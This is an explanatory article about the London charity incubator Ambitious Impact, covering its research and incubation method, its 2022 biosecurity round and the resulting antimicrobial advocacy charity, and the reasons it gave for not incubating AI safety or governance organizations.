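# Ambitious Impact and the question of incubating AI governance organizations

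## What Ambitious Impact does and how it chooses which charities to start

Ambitious Impact (AIM) is a London nonprofit that starts other nonprofits. Its researchers look for charities that do not exist yet and would do a great deal of good per dollar. AIM then incubates them, which means it recruits founders, trains them for two months and introduces them to donors who can fund their first year of work. AIM comes out of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide where money and effort do the most good. Most of AIM's charities work on health in poorer countries or the welfare of farmed animals. Since at least October 2023, people in the movement have publicly asked why AIM does not incubate charities that address the dangers of artificial intelligence.

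### Origin and change of name

AIM's method of choosing an idea through systematic research and then building an organization around it is a little older than AIM itself. Joey Savoie, one of AIM's two co-founders, had earlier helped start Charity Science Health, which used mobile phones to raise vaccination rates in India, as he recalled in *AMA with Ambitious Impact’s Co-founder & CEO Joey Savoie*. That charity and Fortify Health, which works with Indian mills to add nutrients to wheat flour, were early trials of the method. Both went well enough that a formal incubation program followed in 2018. Charity Entrepreneurship argued in its founding announcement that people start too few effective charities because a founder needs several rare skills as well as a good idea. It promised to recommend charities to start each year, much as the charity evaluator GiveWell recommends charities to donors.

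Ambitious Impact was called Charity Entrepreneurship (CE) until February 2024. By then it had launched 31 projects in five years and had added programs for grantmakers, researchers and people starting fundraising organizations. In *Ambitious Impact (AIM)*, Joey and Sarek (2024) explained the new umbrella name. Hundreds of talented applicants were not quite suited to founding a charity, and opening other careers to them looked like the most plausible way to double the organization's impact. Joey and Sarek announced no new cause, and they expected most resources to stay with the incubation program, which still uses the old name. The legal entity also uses it, at least in Charity Entrepreneurship's *Trustees’ Annual Report for the year ended 31 March 2024* (2024), which lists "Ambitious Impact" under "other names".

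### The two-month program

Most charities begin with a founder who already has a cause, but AIM works in reverse, according to Coefficient Giving's *How One Incubator Has Helped Launch 50 High-Impact Nonprofits* (2026), an interview with Samantha Kagel, who became AIM's chief executive in December 2025. (Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has funded AIM, so the interview is friendly.) A small cohort trains full time for about eight weeks, mostly online, with two weeks in person, and AIM covers the costs. Participants learn to read scientific evidence, estimate cost-effectiveness, budget and plan a pilot through joint projects, changing partners and ideas until they find a combination that works.

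Alumni value that search for a co-founder more than any other part of the program, according to Charity Entrepreneurship's *Incubation Program*. Kagel says co-founder breakups are a common reason for sound ideas to fail, and AIM now tries to bring out conflict early in the program to see how a pair handles it.

At the end of the program, the founders pitch to AIM's seed network, a group of donors who mostly give between $10,000 and $200,000 a year. Each donor reads the research reports and proposals and decides alone what to fund. The program page lists grants of up to $190,000. The four charities in Ambitious Impact's *Announcing four new charities!* (2025) raised $696,000 in total, an average of $174,000 each. AIM says about 95% of proposed charities get seed money, while Coefficient Giving reports that roughly 85% of participants do. The figures may differ only because one counts projects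 and the other counts people.

Charity Entrepreneurship's 2025 call for applicants gives AIM's totals as more than 50 charities launched since 2018 and more than $68 million raised by them. The same two figures still appeared in the second half of 2026 in Charity Entrepreneurship's *Launch a charity that could transform animal welfare*, so the money raised is probably higher by now. The number of people reached is much less certain, because the 2025 call gives 75 million in one paragraph and 35 million in another. "Reached" is also a vague term. On its donor page, *Fund the next generation of the world's most effective charities*, AIM credits a single charity with about 35 million listeners to radio dramas on family planning in Nigeria.

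Kagel says about a quarter of the charities close within two years, while the figure on AIM's donor page is about a fifth. Kagel thinks the rate could well be higher, since a portfolio of risky bets ought to contain many failures.

### How a research round works

A round begins with a cause area. In *Ask Charity Entrepreneurship Anything* (2022), a public question session by Zarosa, Sarek and Joey, staff answering on AIM's behalf said that it generally looks for areas where its impact can be "significant, legible and measurable". AIM spends far more effort comparing ideas within a cause than comparing causes. In a 2026 taxonomy of charity ideas, it wrote that it does only a small amount of targeted research into which areas to study. This matters for AI because the detailed procedure described below starts only once AIM has accepted a cause.

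Charity Entrepreneurship's *Our Research Process 2021-2022* sets out the stages, with the hours that staff spend on each:

1. Design the round (about 150 hours). Researchers fix the criteria and the benchmark, and do a test run.
2. Learn the topic (about 100 hours).
3. Make a long list of 200 to 350 ideas (about 50 hours), from reading, experts and organizations in the field. A 2022 round on global health produced more than 300.
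4. Cut the list to about 60 (about 190 hours). Two researchers rate each idea independently, taking between 2 and 12 minutes apiece.
5. Cut it to about 15 (about 130 hours). Each idea gets half an hour on the strength of the evidence, half an hour on how hard it would be to carry out, and half an hour on a rough numerical model.
6. Investigate those ideas for 5 to 10 hours each (about 150 hours in all). Researchers interview experts and look for evidence against the idea. Between 5 and 10 ideas survive, and these are the shortlist.
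7. Write in-depth reports on the shortlist (700 to 900 hours). A report traces every causal step from the charity's work to the benefit, compares countries, maps the people whose cooperation the charity needs, and estimates cost-effectiveness. Outside experts review it, and a final meeting recommends two to four ideas.

A short implementation report for the founders follows. The whole round takes roughly 1,500 to 1,700 hours, about half of them spent on the shortlist. Most ideas are cut early, after a few minutes of attention from two people. In that time, a rater can do little to assess an idea whose case takes an hour to explain.

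AIM has adjusted the numbers over the years. In 2020 it started from over 1,000 ideas in four cause areas, according to Charity Entrepreneurship's *Idea Sort Report*. More recent rounds have taken about six months. One in the first half of 2025 produced five new recommendations, and one in the second half produced four, as Charity Entrepreneurship announced in early 2026. According to its methods site, AIM now also accepts ideas from trusted collaborators and applicants outside these rounds, provided that the ideas meet the same criteria.

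### The bar an idea has to clear

In its 2021–2022 process, AIM set the bar for global health policy at five times the cost-effectiveness of the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), which hands out bednets, and of GiveWell's other top charities. In October 2022, AIM staff member Steve Thompson described "at least 5 X AMF" as the research team's traditional target. AIM's methods site now has only "a certain high bar", without a number.

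The usual unit for human health is the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), which is one year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. AIM estimates a charity's cost per DALY averted, counting only DALYs that nobody else would have averted and allowing for what the staff could have done elsewhere. It estimated $150 to $320 per DALY for training brick-kiln workers in South Asia to burn fuel more cleanly, and $1 per DALY in Indonesia for a charity that campaigns for less salt in processed food. Policy ideas can score this well because one reform covers a whole country, but the score then depends on a guess about whether the reform will happen.

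The bar was the first of five criteria that AIM applied to policy ideas, in order of priority. The next three were few ways for a new charity to fail, variety among the recommendations, and good evidence. The last was highest expected value, meaning the size of the benefit multiplied by its probability. This order is probably the most informative part of the document for anyone who wants AIM to work on AI. The usual argument for AI work puts expected value first: the stakes are so large that even a modest chance of helping is worth a great deal. A researcher who follows AIM's list would consider how a new charity might fail and how good the evidence is before considering expected value.

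### Generalist founders and early feedback

AIM mostly recruits people with no background in the problem they will work on. Thompson gave the reasons in 2022. Hardly anybody is an expert in eliminating lead paint or running educational radio advertisements in Africa, so a search for experts would turn up few candidates, and founders learn the subject in their first year. Thompson also argued that someone who runs a charity for three years will be better at running it than someone who spends the first two of those years at a consultancy. Kagel values grit and a stubborn focus on impact more than credentials.

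The Lead Exposure Elimination Project (LEEP) is AIM's best evidence that such founders can change government policy. In its first year it persuaded Malawi's government to act against lead paint, and Kagel says it now works with governments in more than 40 countries. By contrast, the Center for Effective Aid Policy, based on an idea AIM recommended in 2022, tried to influence how governments spend foreign aid and closed in 2024. According to Ambitious Impact's *Introducing the Specialist Founder Track of Charity Entrepreneurship Incubation Program* (2026), the post-mortem found that outsiders with no relationships inside the aid agencies had great trouble persuading them. AIM is now seeking people with years of experience inside such agencies for a second attempt. It has also opened this specialist track for the salt charity, which it had offered to five cohorts in a row without finding the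 right founders.

AIM's 2026 taxonomy offers an explanation for the difference. It sorts ideas by how much their success depends on the charity's own work and how much on persuading others to act. Regulators had few objections to banning lead paint and mainly lacked information and technical help, which LEEP could supply. A charity that wants higher tobacco taxes faces an organized industry and has to build a coalition. Work that depends on persuading others requires networks and credibility, and AIM warns that it can take years with little visible progress.

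Slow progress is a problem for AIM because its method relies on early feedback loops, meaning measurements that show within months or a few years whether a charity is succeeding. Karolina Sarek, the other co-founder, explained in 2022 that desk research can settle only some questions, especially in neglected fields. AIM therefore limits the time it spends on desk research and leaves some questions for the founders to answer through quick experiments. The Maternal Health Initiative, an AIM charity that worked on family planning after childbirth, is an example of this process working as intended. The published evidence looked strong, but the founders' own data showed that earlier studies had tracked the wrong outcomes, and the charity shut down. Kagel considers this a good failure, and says the "real" failures are charities that carry on for too long with middling results. If a charity's results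 take ten years to appear, nobody at AIM can tell in time whether it should shut down.

### Where AI would fit

According to the EA Forum's *Ambitious Impact* page, last edited in August 2024, AIM had mostly worked in global health and development, animal welfare, biosecurity, and "EA meta" (organizations that serve the effective altruism movement). The page also lists a few charities for mental wellbeing and climate change, but does not include AI.

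People who wanted AI on that list have usually talked about AI safety, which is technical or other work to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. AI governance is the laws, standards and institutions that steer how AI is built and used, and the work of shaping them. It is part of technology policy, which is government policy on new technologies.

Many people who prioritize AI do so because of longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a leading moral priority. In 2022, describing what the whole AIM team agreed on, Sarek wrote that they were less focused on longtermism than most committed effective altruists because of a shared view about what one can know. Asked about the remote side effects of family planning, she replied that AIM gives little weight to very uncertain long-term effects until there is better evidence.

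Comparative advantage also matters. An organization has reason to do the work for which it gives up less than others would. An incubator might be able to start decent AI charities and still do more good by leaving them to someone else, if it would have to drop health and animal charities that nobody else would start.

Much of AI governance seems to lie towards the persuading end of AIM's spectrum, since binding rules for AI companies need legislators to act against firms with a lot of money at stake. Such work would probably need founders with inside experience and take a long time to show results. Other work, such as technical help for a regulator that already wants to write a standard, may be closer to LEEP's. AIM can also adapt its method. In a 2027 round on animal welfare, it will mostly give founders a problem to explore instead of a finished plan. AIM explained in *AIM’s new approach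 to incubating for the animals (applications open!)* that it is doing this because the field has few well-tested interventions that others are not already pursuing. Much the same could be said of AI governance. The harder obstacle to using AIM's method for AI governance is the cost-effectiveness estimate, which would need a probability of disaster and a guess at how far one small charity could lower it.

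AIM came closest to incubating AI governance organizations in 2022, when it ran a research round on pandemics and other biological threats. In 2023, it said that it did not expect to work on AI.

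## 2022 to mid-2023: research on policy and catastrophic risk

In 2022 AIM ran a research round on health security, which it defined as "anything that minimizes the danger of acute public health events". The definition covers natural, accidental and deliberate pandemics, as well as antimicrobial resistance. Some of these dangers could in principle kill most of humanity, so the round is the best evidence of how AIM handles a cause that people often rank alongside AI safety.

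Ambitious Impact and weeatquince (2023), in *CE*, gave the fullest account of the round. Weeatquince is the forum name of Sam Hilton, AIM's research director. The post switches between "we" and "I", so it mixes AIM's position with Hilton's own.

### Why AIM chose health security

AIM had "no clear overarching organizational view or policy" on how much it values preventing catastrophes. Hilton described what staff tended to think, but warned that the description probably fitted nobody exactly. Staff generally believed that preventing extinction is worthwhile, but doubted that anyone can know what the biggest future risks are, especially when the estimates rest on speculation about future technologies. They also doubted that an organization can succeed without a clear way to measure its effect.

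Both doubts came from how staff ranked evidence. They trusted trials, data from existing charities and historical frequencies more than theoretical argument, though they counted theory as evidence and looked for cases where it agreed with the rest. AIM calls this cluster thinking, which means deciding by whether several kinds of evidence agree rather than by one model's result. This approach makes AI a harder case than pandemics, because pandemics have a long historical record and AI catastrophes have none. It doesn't imply that an AI catastrophe would matter less.

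AIM's staff had said much the same in a public question session in late 2022. Asked about AIM's "midtermist" approach, they answered that some causes usually left to longtermists might contain ideas with concrete feedback loops, and that this thought had led them to health security. They were "very sceptical" of their ability to know the biggest risks more than 50 years ahead. Zarosa and colleagues also gave refuges, where a few people could survive a disaster that kills nearly everyone else, as an example of an idea AIM was less keen on. Staff said the risk of such a disaster was not necessarily low, but nobody could measure a refuge's value in the short or medium term, and refuges would help less in any smaller disaster.

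The same outlook shaped AIM's estimates, which compared ideas by the lives they would save over the next 50 years. Hilton called this a proxy and said that AIM also cared about lives after that. He justified it by saying that pandemic deaths are probably heavy-tailed, meaning that a few enormous events account for most of the expected deaths. If so, a charity that saves many lives in expectation over 50 years will usually also reduce the most extreme risks. That seems reasonable for most pandemic work, but the measure gives no weight to later generations, which many longtermists consider the main reason to prevent extinction.

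AIM was looking for ideas that would both lower the risk of a global catastrophe and produce health gains that a new charity could measure within a few years. Hilton called this combination a "sweet spot". Health security seemed promising because smaller outbreaks happen often.

### From 200 ideas to two

Charity Entrepreneurship published a tracker of the round. Staff listed over 200 ideas and reworked them into about 150. Two or three people spent 5 to 15 minutes on each and kept 41. Short evidence reviews, expert opinions and rough cost-effectiveness estimates then cut the 41 to between 10 and 15. New technologies had their own list, with about 40 entries according to the tracker and about 30 according to Hilton. Five-hour reviews reduced that list to between six and eight.

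The tracker sorts charity ideas into pandemic preparedness, antimicrobial resistance, general risk preparedness, health systems and "other". It has no category for AI, and none of the seven ideas AIM studied in depth concerns AI.

| Idea | AIM's decision |
|---|---|
| Campaign for subscription payments for new antimicrobials | Recommended |
| Promote academic guidelines on dangerous "dual-use" research | Recommended |
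| Develop priority biotechnology, such as rapid tests and protective equipment | Liked, but left to others |
| Campaign for investment in biosecurity technology | Not recommended |
| Campaign against deforestation, so that fewer animal diseases reach people | Not recommended |
| Model what drives antimicrobial resistance | Not recommended |
| Chlorinate water in poorer countries | Not recommended |

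AIM was "very excited" about the biotechnology idea but not sure that it was "best positioned" to get it started. Hilton did not explain the doubt, but he said he was less confident in AIM's ranking of technologies than in its ranking of other interventions, where AIM had experience. Funding may also have mattered, since a seed grant of at most $200,000 does not pay for much product development. AIM was therefore willing to rate an idea highly but leave it to others with a comparative advantage. It could easily reach the same conclusion about technical AI safety research.

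Health security was harder to research than AIM's usual subjects. Akhil Bansal, who worked on the round, said in the 2022 question session that cost-effectiveness estimates depended heavily on assumptions about how likely and how bad future pandemics would be, and that these uncertainties multiplied. His team relied more than usual on expert opinion and theory. It also had to consider information hazards, facts that could help somebody do harm. Even so, Hilton, who led AIM's research, thought AIM had ranked the ideas fairly successfully despite the scarce data, though he admitted that his impression was weak evidence. He believed that nobody had previously published a systematic ranking of interventions against biological risks, or against any existential risk.

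In a comment under the post, John Halstead pointed out that gene synthesis is getting cheaper, which could give many more people access to biological weapons. He thought this risk was much larger than other biological risks over the next 10 to 20 years. Hilton replied that AIM had not looked into gene synthesis and "might have missed something there". The exchange suggests that AIM's method might fail on dangers that come mostly from future technology, which its staff found hard to credit.

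### The two recommended ideas

Charity Entrepreneurship's *Apply now to start a nonprofit in Biosecurity or Large-Scale Global Health* (2023) presented both ideas to would-be founders. The antimicrobial idea addresses a market failure. A new antibiotic can cost over a billion dollars to develop, but doctors use it as little as possible to keep microbes from becoming resistant. Sales are therefore low, and most large drug companies have left the field. Under a subscription model, a government pays the developer for access to the drug, however little doctors prescribe. This is a "pull" incentive because the government pays for a finished drug rather than for research. AIM wanted a charity to campaign for such payments in the United States and other rich countries, including by supporting the PASTEUR Act, a bill in the US Congress that would create them.

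Dual-use research of concern is well-intended research that can lead to harm through an accident or deliberate misuse. For example, a laboratory might make a new pathogen to study it, and the pathogen might then escape. AIM looked at a dozen past attempts to make research safer, from animal testing to human cloning, and concluded that a charity would have to work with academics. The charity would persuade universities and funders to adopt guidelines, and laws could follow once enough researchers agreed.

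AIM estimated that such research would cause about 1.5 million deaths a year in expectation over the next 50 years. Ben Stewart, another commenter, worked backwards through the spreadsheet and asked if the figure assumed one pandemic that kills 80 million people in that period, which comes to 1.6 million a year. AIM thought that a successful charity might save a million lives over the 50 years, "with extremely high uncertainty", or a little over 1% of the expected deaths. AIM recommended the idea even though its estimate, like many estimates of AI risk, relied on a small and largely guessed probability of a very large disaster.

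According to Hilton, neither idea was ideal for AIM. AIM tries to limit how many ways a charity can fail, so it may accept a radical cause or a radical approach but is unlikely to accept both. The dual-use idea had a radical cause, but Hilton hoped its approach would allow steady measurement. The antimicrobial idea had a conventional cause but needed several governments to change policy. A charity that campaigned for binding international rules on advanced AI would probably count as radical in both cause and approach.

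### Estimating the chance of changing a law

AIM's estimate for the PASTEUR Act shows how much guesswork it accepts in policy work. If the charity's own spending is the only cost, the calculation is roughly:

cost per DALY = charity's spending ÷ (increase in the chance of passage × DALYs averted if the bill passes)

AIM's main estimate was that advocacy would raise the chance of passage from 7.5% to 20%. Hilton supplied a second estimate, from 10% to 17.5%. In its call for founders, AIM put the cost of the campaign at $0.10 per DALY, or $110 if government spending is included.

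Stewart thought the increases looked too high for a body as large and complicated as the US Congress. He cited a review of lobbying that gave a central estimate of 2.5% and an academic study that found an average effect of 0.05 percentage points. He also expected a new charity to do worse than the average professional lobbyist.

Hilton defended the numbers with AIM's case studies. AIM had found a success rate of 48% in 84 cases of road safety policy and 47% in 62 cases of food fortification policy. It scaled these rates down for its models, and its estimates for other policy ideas mostly fell between 5% and 40%. Hilton also mentioned LEEP, which had changed policy within six months, and his own experience in British politics. He thought a charity gets the most per dollar from a bill that might well pass anyway and needs only a little help. But he said that his 7.5 points were "guesswork",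 based on cases mostly from outside the United States, and that experienced American advocates might persuade him to change them.

The case studies are weaker evidence than they appear. Some of the laws would have passed without a campaign, so a 48% success rate does not mean that campaigning raises the chance of success by 48 percentage points. Successful campaigns are also easier to find, as AIM's staff acknowledged in 2022 when they wrote under Charity Entrepreneurship's call for applicants that their success rates might be "somewhat of an overestimate". The rate also depends heavily on the subject. Only 13 of 74 campaigns to ban imports of animal products succeeded, or about 18%, and they took 5.2 years on average. Stewart's figures were not solid either. Matt Lerner, who wrote the lobbying review, said in the discussion that his 2.5% was only a rough impression from reading the studies.

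Stewart himself noticed that the dispute hardly affects the conclusion. Even if advocacy adds only 0.03 percentage points, about 1/400 of the increase in AIM's main estimate, the charity's cost per DALY averted rises only from ten cents to $35. Government spending adds about $110 per DALY in either case, because the government pays only if the bill passes.

Stewart's later question about the benefits was more damaging. In the discussion under Charity Entrepreneurship's *CE*, he asked whether the model assumed that nobody would develop any new antibiotics for 50 years without the Act. Hilton believed that it allowed for a few, but agreed that this was probably too optimistic about the Act's effect, since somebody is likely to do something about resistance in the next few decades.

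People who want AIM to work on AI governance can take some encouragement from this exchange. AIM recommended a charity by multiplying a guessed probability by an enormous benefit, as the usual argument for AI work does. But antibiotic resistance already causes about 47 million DALYs a year, by the estimates AIM used, so AIM had to guess only the charity's influence. The argument for AI work also requires a guess about the size of the harm.

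### Hilton's views and the policy guide

Three of the five ideas AIM offered founders in 2022 were campaigns to change government policy, on road safety, tobacco taxes and foreign aid, so it had no objection to policy work in general.

Hilton was more enthusiastic about policy than many of AIM's founders. Before joining AIM and early in his time there, he coordinated a group in the UK Parliament that promotes the interests of future generations. Some time after the 2024 name change, he introduced AIM's guide to launching a policy charity, which explains what policy jobs involve, how to bring about change and how to measure it. He wrote that the British government had publicly committed in 2021 to review how it assesses risk, after he had spent months asking it to. He could not tell how much difference he had made, but had found little sign of anyone else asking. Experiences like this had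 convinced him that changing policy is "really just not that hard". AIM wanted more founders who would try it, and Hilton was surprised by its founders' reluctance, although he understood their worries about slow feedback and poor measurement.

In an early 2022 interview, Hear This Idea's *Sam Hilton on Charity Entrepreneurship, Exploratory Altruism, and Longtermist Policy*, he also said he personally thought AIM should be willing to consider "preventing existential risks". Given AIM's "hesitancy", he hoped somebody would start a similar incubator for longtermist charities. He thought longtermists were too inclined to do more research before trying anything, and so never learned by doing.

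Hilton worried that some longtermist charities would never fail, because nobody could measure what they achieved. He thought policy charities were different, because one can track which policies changed and what part the charity played, whether the policy is meant to help people now or in a century. If he is right, AIM's demand for feedback does not rule out AI governance. But knowing which laws passed would only partly resolve AIM's doubts, because it would not show whether those laws made a catastrophe less likely.

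The interviewers asked Hilton why AI did not feature more in his parliamentary work. He said it was important and his group did work on it, but AI policy seemed "less tractable right now" than pandemic prevention or general risk management, which had attracted much more interest since COVID. He was talking about the UK Parliament, months before the release of ChatGPT, so the remark is poor evidence of what AIM thought about AI. He also ranked unknown risks as the biggest of the century by a significant margin, which helps explain why he cared so much about general preparedness.

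In the 2022 question session, Karolina Sarek likewise welcomed the idea of other incubators. The closest attempt she knew of in effective altruism, the Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project, had closed after a year of scoping.

### What became of the two ideas

The antimicrobial idea became the Alliance for Reducing Microbial Resistance (ARMoR), one of four charities in Charity Entrepreneurship's *Presenting* (2023). Its founders focused on the European Union, a large antibiotics market that was already rewriting its pharmaceutical law. They treated their first year as a test of whether governments would listen to a small new organization, and were prepared to close or change course if not. ARMoR's *One year of doing advocacy on antimicrobial resistance* reports that the group got wording on subscription models and global access into the European Parliament's draft, and that more than ten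 governments discussed pull incentives using ARMoR's cost-benefit analysis.

ARMoR put its cost at $950 per life saved. It assumed that the organizations working on the issue together had a 10% chance of bringing in an EU-wide incentive a year sooner and improving its design, and it claimed 7.5% of the credit. That is equivalent to a 0.75% chance of ARMoR causing the change alone. AIM's estimates for the PASTEUR Act had credited advocacy with 7.5 and 12.5 percentage points. After a year of doing the work, ARMoR estimated its own influence at no more than a tenth of those figures, though the two cases are not strictly comparable and ARMoR was trying to be conservative.

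The results so far are mixed. The revised EU law creates a pull incentive, but it is a voucher that extends a company's exclusive right to sell a drug. ARMoR had warned in its first-year report that such a voucher had serious design problems and would be much less effective. The law firm Hogan Lovells says the EU will grant at most five of these vouchers over 15 years unless it extends the scheme, and that the law should come into force in the last quarter of 2026. In a late 2025 update, ARMoR said it was still working on a better incentive and had secured about half of its $280,000 budget for 2026. It also said its analysis had helped advocates in Australia and Switzerland win commitments towards national schemes.

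The PASTEUR Act has not passed. Members of the House of Representatives reintroduced it in early 2026, and CIDRAP's *Updated PASTEUR Act reintroduced in Congress to boost antibiotic development* noted that it had not received a floor vote since it was first introduced in 2020. Five senators sponsored the U.S. Senate's *PASTEUR Act of 2026* (2026) that June. Because ARMoR went to Europe instead, the bill's slow progress does not test AIM's estimate of what advocacy can do, but it suggests that even a low starting chance of passage was not too pessimistic.

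Nobody seems to have started the dual-use charity, and AIM's list of charities from the 2023 program includes nothing on the subject. AIM had warned from the beginning that this idea, "more than most", needed founders with a very specific background. Charity Entrepreneurship's *Preventing pandemic risks from dual-use research* still describes the pair AIM is looking for: a respected scientist, such as a virologist, and a senior policy professional who has worked on biosecurity or global health. Few people like that apply to a program for generalists. When AIM opened a separate track for specialists in 2026, it chose two other ideas.

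Hilton's June 2023 post contains AIM's first public indication of what would come next. Writing in the first person, he predicted that AIM was "unlikely" to take up another cause that crosses into existential risk prevention in the near future, because it would want to see how "these charities" did first. AIM had not yet launched either charity, and it went on to launch only ARMoR, which it had justified mainly by near-term health. AIM may learn from ARMoR whether a small charity can influence drug policy, but it can learn little about whether one can make a global catastrophe less likely.

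## October 2023 to 2024: why AIM declined to incubate AI organizations

Four months after Hilton's prediction, Yanni (2023) asked on the EA Forum why AIM had no program for AI safety (*Why isn't there a Charity Entrepreneurship program for AI Safety?*). Yanni guessed that talented people who wanted to work on the problem outnumbered the jobs by a hundred to one. Yanni doubted that those turned away would move to other good causes, and feared that some would end up making AI more powerful. Joey Savoie, then AIM's chief executive, replied within two hours.

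### What Savoie said

Savoie called his reply a "quick response from CE", so it counts as AIM's position. He made three points:

- AIM was not short of money and did not expect to work on AI in the future, however much funding was available. Donors had offered it money for this many times.
- Plenty of organizations were trying to do this or had tried. Savoie named Rethink Priorities (a research organization), Impact Academy, the Centre for Effective Altruism and the Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project.
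- Those incubators had not yet produced much, even though the field had substantial funding and unused talent. For the reasons, Savoie pointed to the Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project's post-mortem and to AIM's own advice for people starting incubators.

Savoie's forecast was firmer than Hilton's because it did not depend on how the biosecurity charities did, but it was not a promise.

Another user, Elliot Davies, suspected that Savoie's real, unstated reason was doubt that AI safety was important. In this second reply, Savoie described staff views rather than organizational policy. He said that 0% of AIM's staff, including himself, named AI as their top cause area. He thought their reasons varied but clustered around "something close to epistemic scepticism", meaning doubt that anyone can know enough about the problem, or about how to affect it, to rank it first. He added that this was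 roughly his own view.

The 0% figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because AIM hires people to start health and animal charities, and someone who thinks AI matters most is unlikely to apply. It also doesn't show whether staff ranked AI second or last. Davies pointed out that "not a top cause area" does not mean "not important", and asked whether Savoie personally believed that effective altruists should be working on AI safety. Savoie did not answer in the thread. Hilton had written in June that staff generally thought preventing extinction was worthwhile, so they may have doubted what anyone could know or achieve rather than whether a catastrophe would matter. Nobody at AIM confirmed this inference in the discussion.

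### Discounting uncertain estimates

Savoie explained his scepticism more fully in a September 2025 question session, where he spoke for himself and not for AIM. Someone asked what he would do if expected value strongly favoured one cause but other ways of deciding disagreed; the question was not about AI. Savoie said he would not trade away true expected value, but he discounts models of it according to how uncertain they are, because he thinks uncertain effects usually turn out closer to zero as evidence comes in. He had expressed a similar view before the AI statement, in the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *Should you become a charity entrepreneur?* (April 2023), which the questioner was recalling.

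Statisticians call this kind of discounting shrinkage. It means starting with an expectation (the prior) and pulling each new estimate towards it, more strongly if the estimate is noisy. The numbers below are invented for illustration and don't come from Savoie or AIM.

Suppose that a typical good charity scores 1x, and that scores follow a bell curve on a base-10 logarithmic scale with a standard deviation of 1. About two thirds of charities then score between 0.1x and 10x. Now an analyst estimates that some cause is worth 1,000x, which is 3 on the logarithmic scale. If the estimate's error has standard deviation *s* on the same scale, the new best guess is centred on:

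3 × 1² ÷ (1² + *s*²)

With an error of 1, the formula gives 1.5, so the median is about 32x. With an error of 3, meaning the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand in either direction, the formula gives 0.3, and the median is only about 2x. A sceptic can therefore accept that the calculation for AI gives an enormous number and still conclude that the cause is probably about twice as good as a typical charity.

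The means, about 119x and 22x, are much higher than the medians because a few extreme possibilities pull them up. In the noisier case, roughly two thirds of the mean comes from the 4% chance that the true value is above 100x. Someone who maximizes expected value would therefore choose the uncertain cause over a health charity that is almost certainly worth 10x, while someone who goes by medians would choose the charity.

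Shrinkage alone therefore can't justify Savoie's position, since he says he would not give up true expected value. He would also have to think that extreme outcomes are rarer than in this example, and his remark that uncertain effects tend to turn out small suggests that he does. With a wider prior, in which the standard deviation across causes is 2 instead of 1, the noisy estimate's median rises from 2x to about 8x. People who prioritize AI often think it differs in kind from the causes charities usually work on, which amounts to using a wider prior.

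### The argument from comparative advantage

In his 2023 replies, Savoie also hints at, but does not set out, an argument from comparative advantage that could persuade even someone who ranks AI first. The rest of the argument comes from his *Tips for people considering starting new incubators*, published that May, which is evidently the advice he referred to in his answer.

| Consideration | What Savoie or AIM said | What one has to infer |
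|---|---|---|
| Staff motivation | No staff member ranked AI first | Staff would be worse at choosing and supporting AI charities |
| Expertise | Incubators should concentrate on areas they know | AIM knew too little about AI |
| Feedback loops | AIM wants early, measurable results | AI charities would show results too late |
| Other incubators | Several had tried | AIM would add more in health and animal welfare |

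Savoie's advice makes the inference about expertise fairly safe. AIM had started with two cause areas it knew very well and expanded slowly. He thought almost everyone who asked him about starting an incubator wanted to cover too much. He also believed that the effects of a charity's key decisions multiply, so a charity that gets nine out of ten right will often still have little impact. An incubator that gives good general training but poor advice about the field could therefore lose most of the value.

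He thought good founders were scarce as well. The best fifth of AIM's founders usually produced most of its impact, and he guessed that going from 30 founders a year to 50 might raise the total impact by only a fifth. If that is right, an AI program would have to draw some of the best founders away from the health and animal programs, unless AI attracted strong applicants who would never have considered those.

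The argument about other incubators is the weakest of the four, because Savoie himself noted that they had produced little. That was a reason for AIM to step in if they failed because they lacked skills that AIM had, but a reason to stay out if they failed because AI charities are hard to incubate.

### What happened to other incubators

The Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project ran from April 2020 to May 2021 and spent about $300,000. Kagan (2021), in *What we learned from a year incubating longtermist entrepreneurship*, reported that the project found very few suitable founders. Hundreds of people wanted to start something, but only one to three dozen had a background in both entrepreneurship and longtermism. A ten-week fellowship for ten people led to one funded project. The team also tried to match founders with 15 promising ideas, but only one got as far as an assessment of candidates.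 Most of the ideas needed much more work before anyone could start an organization around them.

The project closed mainly because its three leaders left for other work or study, or did not want to continue alone. Kagan still thought that somebody should incubate longtermist organizations, preferably through specialized programs. She would have worried about an AI or biosecurity incubator whose team had no experience in that field. By that standard AIM was a poor candidate, but Kagan also wanted a team that had started organizations and advised founders, and AIM had done far more of that than most. One critic in the comments thought the project had set its standards too high, because people who built successful effective altruist organizations had often never founded anything before.

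Rethink Priorities made its attempt in 2023 with a method much like AIM's. By its own account, three researchers spent between a few minutes and an hour on each of roughly 300 ideas. They expected that another 5 to 10 hours of work would lead them to drop about 40% of the ideas they had listed as promising. The team seriously considered 19 ideas and looked for founders for four. About two and a half person-years of work produced one new organization, which would prepare students for careers in US policy, and one advocacy project that the team ran itself.

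By December the team was moving away from incubation. Ben Snodin, who had led it, gave three main reasons in personal reflections: funders were harder to persuade than he had expected, the pool of founders was weaker, and AI was a difficult area for generalists. AI projects rarely had a product or a short feedback loop. Founders needed to know the field and the people in it, and they had to care about the risks, because a badly run project could do real harm. Experienced entrepreneurs from outside effective altruism therefore seemed less suitable than he had hoped.

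This supports what one would infer about AIM's expertise and feedback loops. Snodin also came to doubt that scoring ideas systematically had been the best approach, and thought it would have been better to learn in depth how leading people in AI risk saw the field. That is awkward for AIM, whose research depends on systematic comparison. But he listed cohort programs modelled on AIM's among the promising approaches his team had not tried. His account is good evidence that incubating AI projects is difficult, but weaker evidence of how AIM would have done. He held most of these views with low confidence.

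Savoie described a field with plenty of money, but Snodin had trouble with funders. Both accounts may be right, since Snodin's team was fairly junior and funders doubted that it had the experience to run an incubator, whereas donors had approached AIM themselves.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, has a more general objection. In a mid-2026 conversation published by Chen, he said he had advised perhaps two dozen people not to start an incubator, usually because they wanted to incubate in a field where they had never produced anything valuable. He was not talking about AIM, but the objection would apply to it much more in AI than in global health, where its founders had started charities before AIM existed. His standard is also stricter than that of Savoie, who first asks would-be incubators how many successful projects they have founded in any field.

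Habryka was "tentatively excited" about one exception, Austin Chen's incubator Surplus. He holds weekly office hours there, so he is not a neutral judge. Surplus offers $100,000 in investment and a 12-week program in Berkeley, and its first cohort began in July 2026. It backs software projects, including tools that help people reason and coordinate, websites that explain AI, and infrastructure for the AI safety community.

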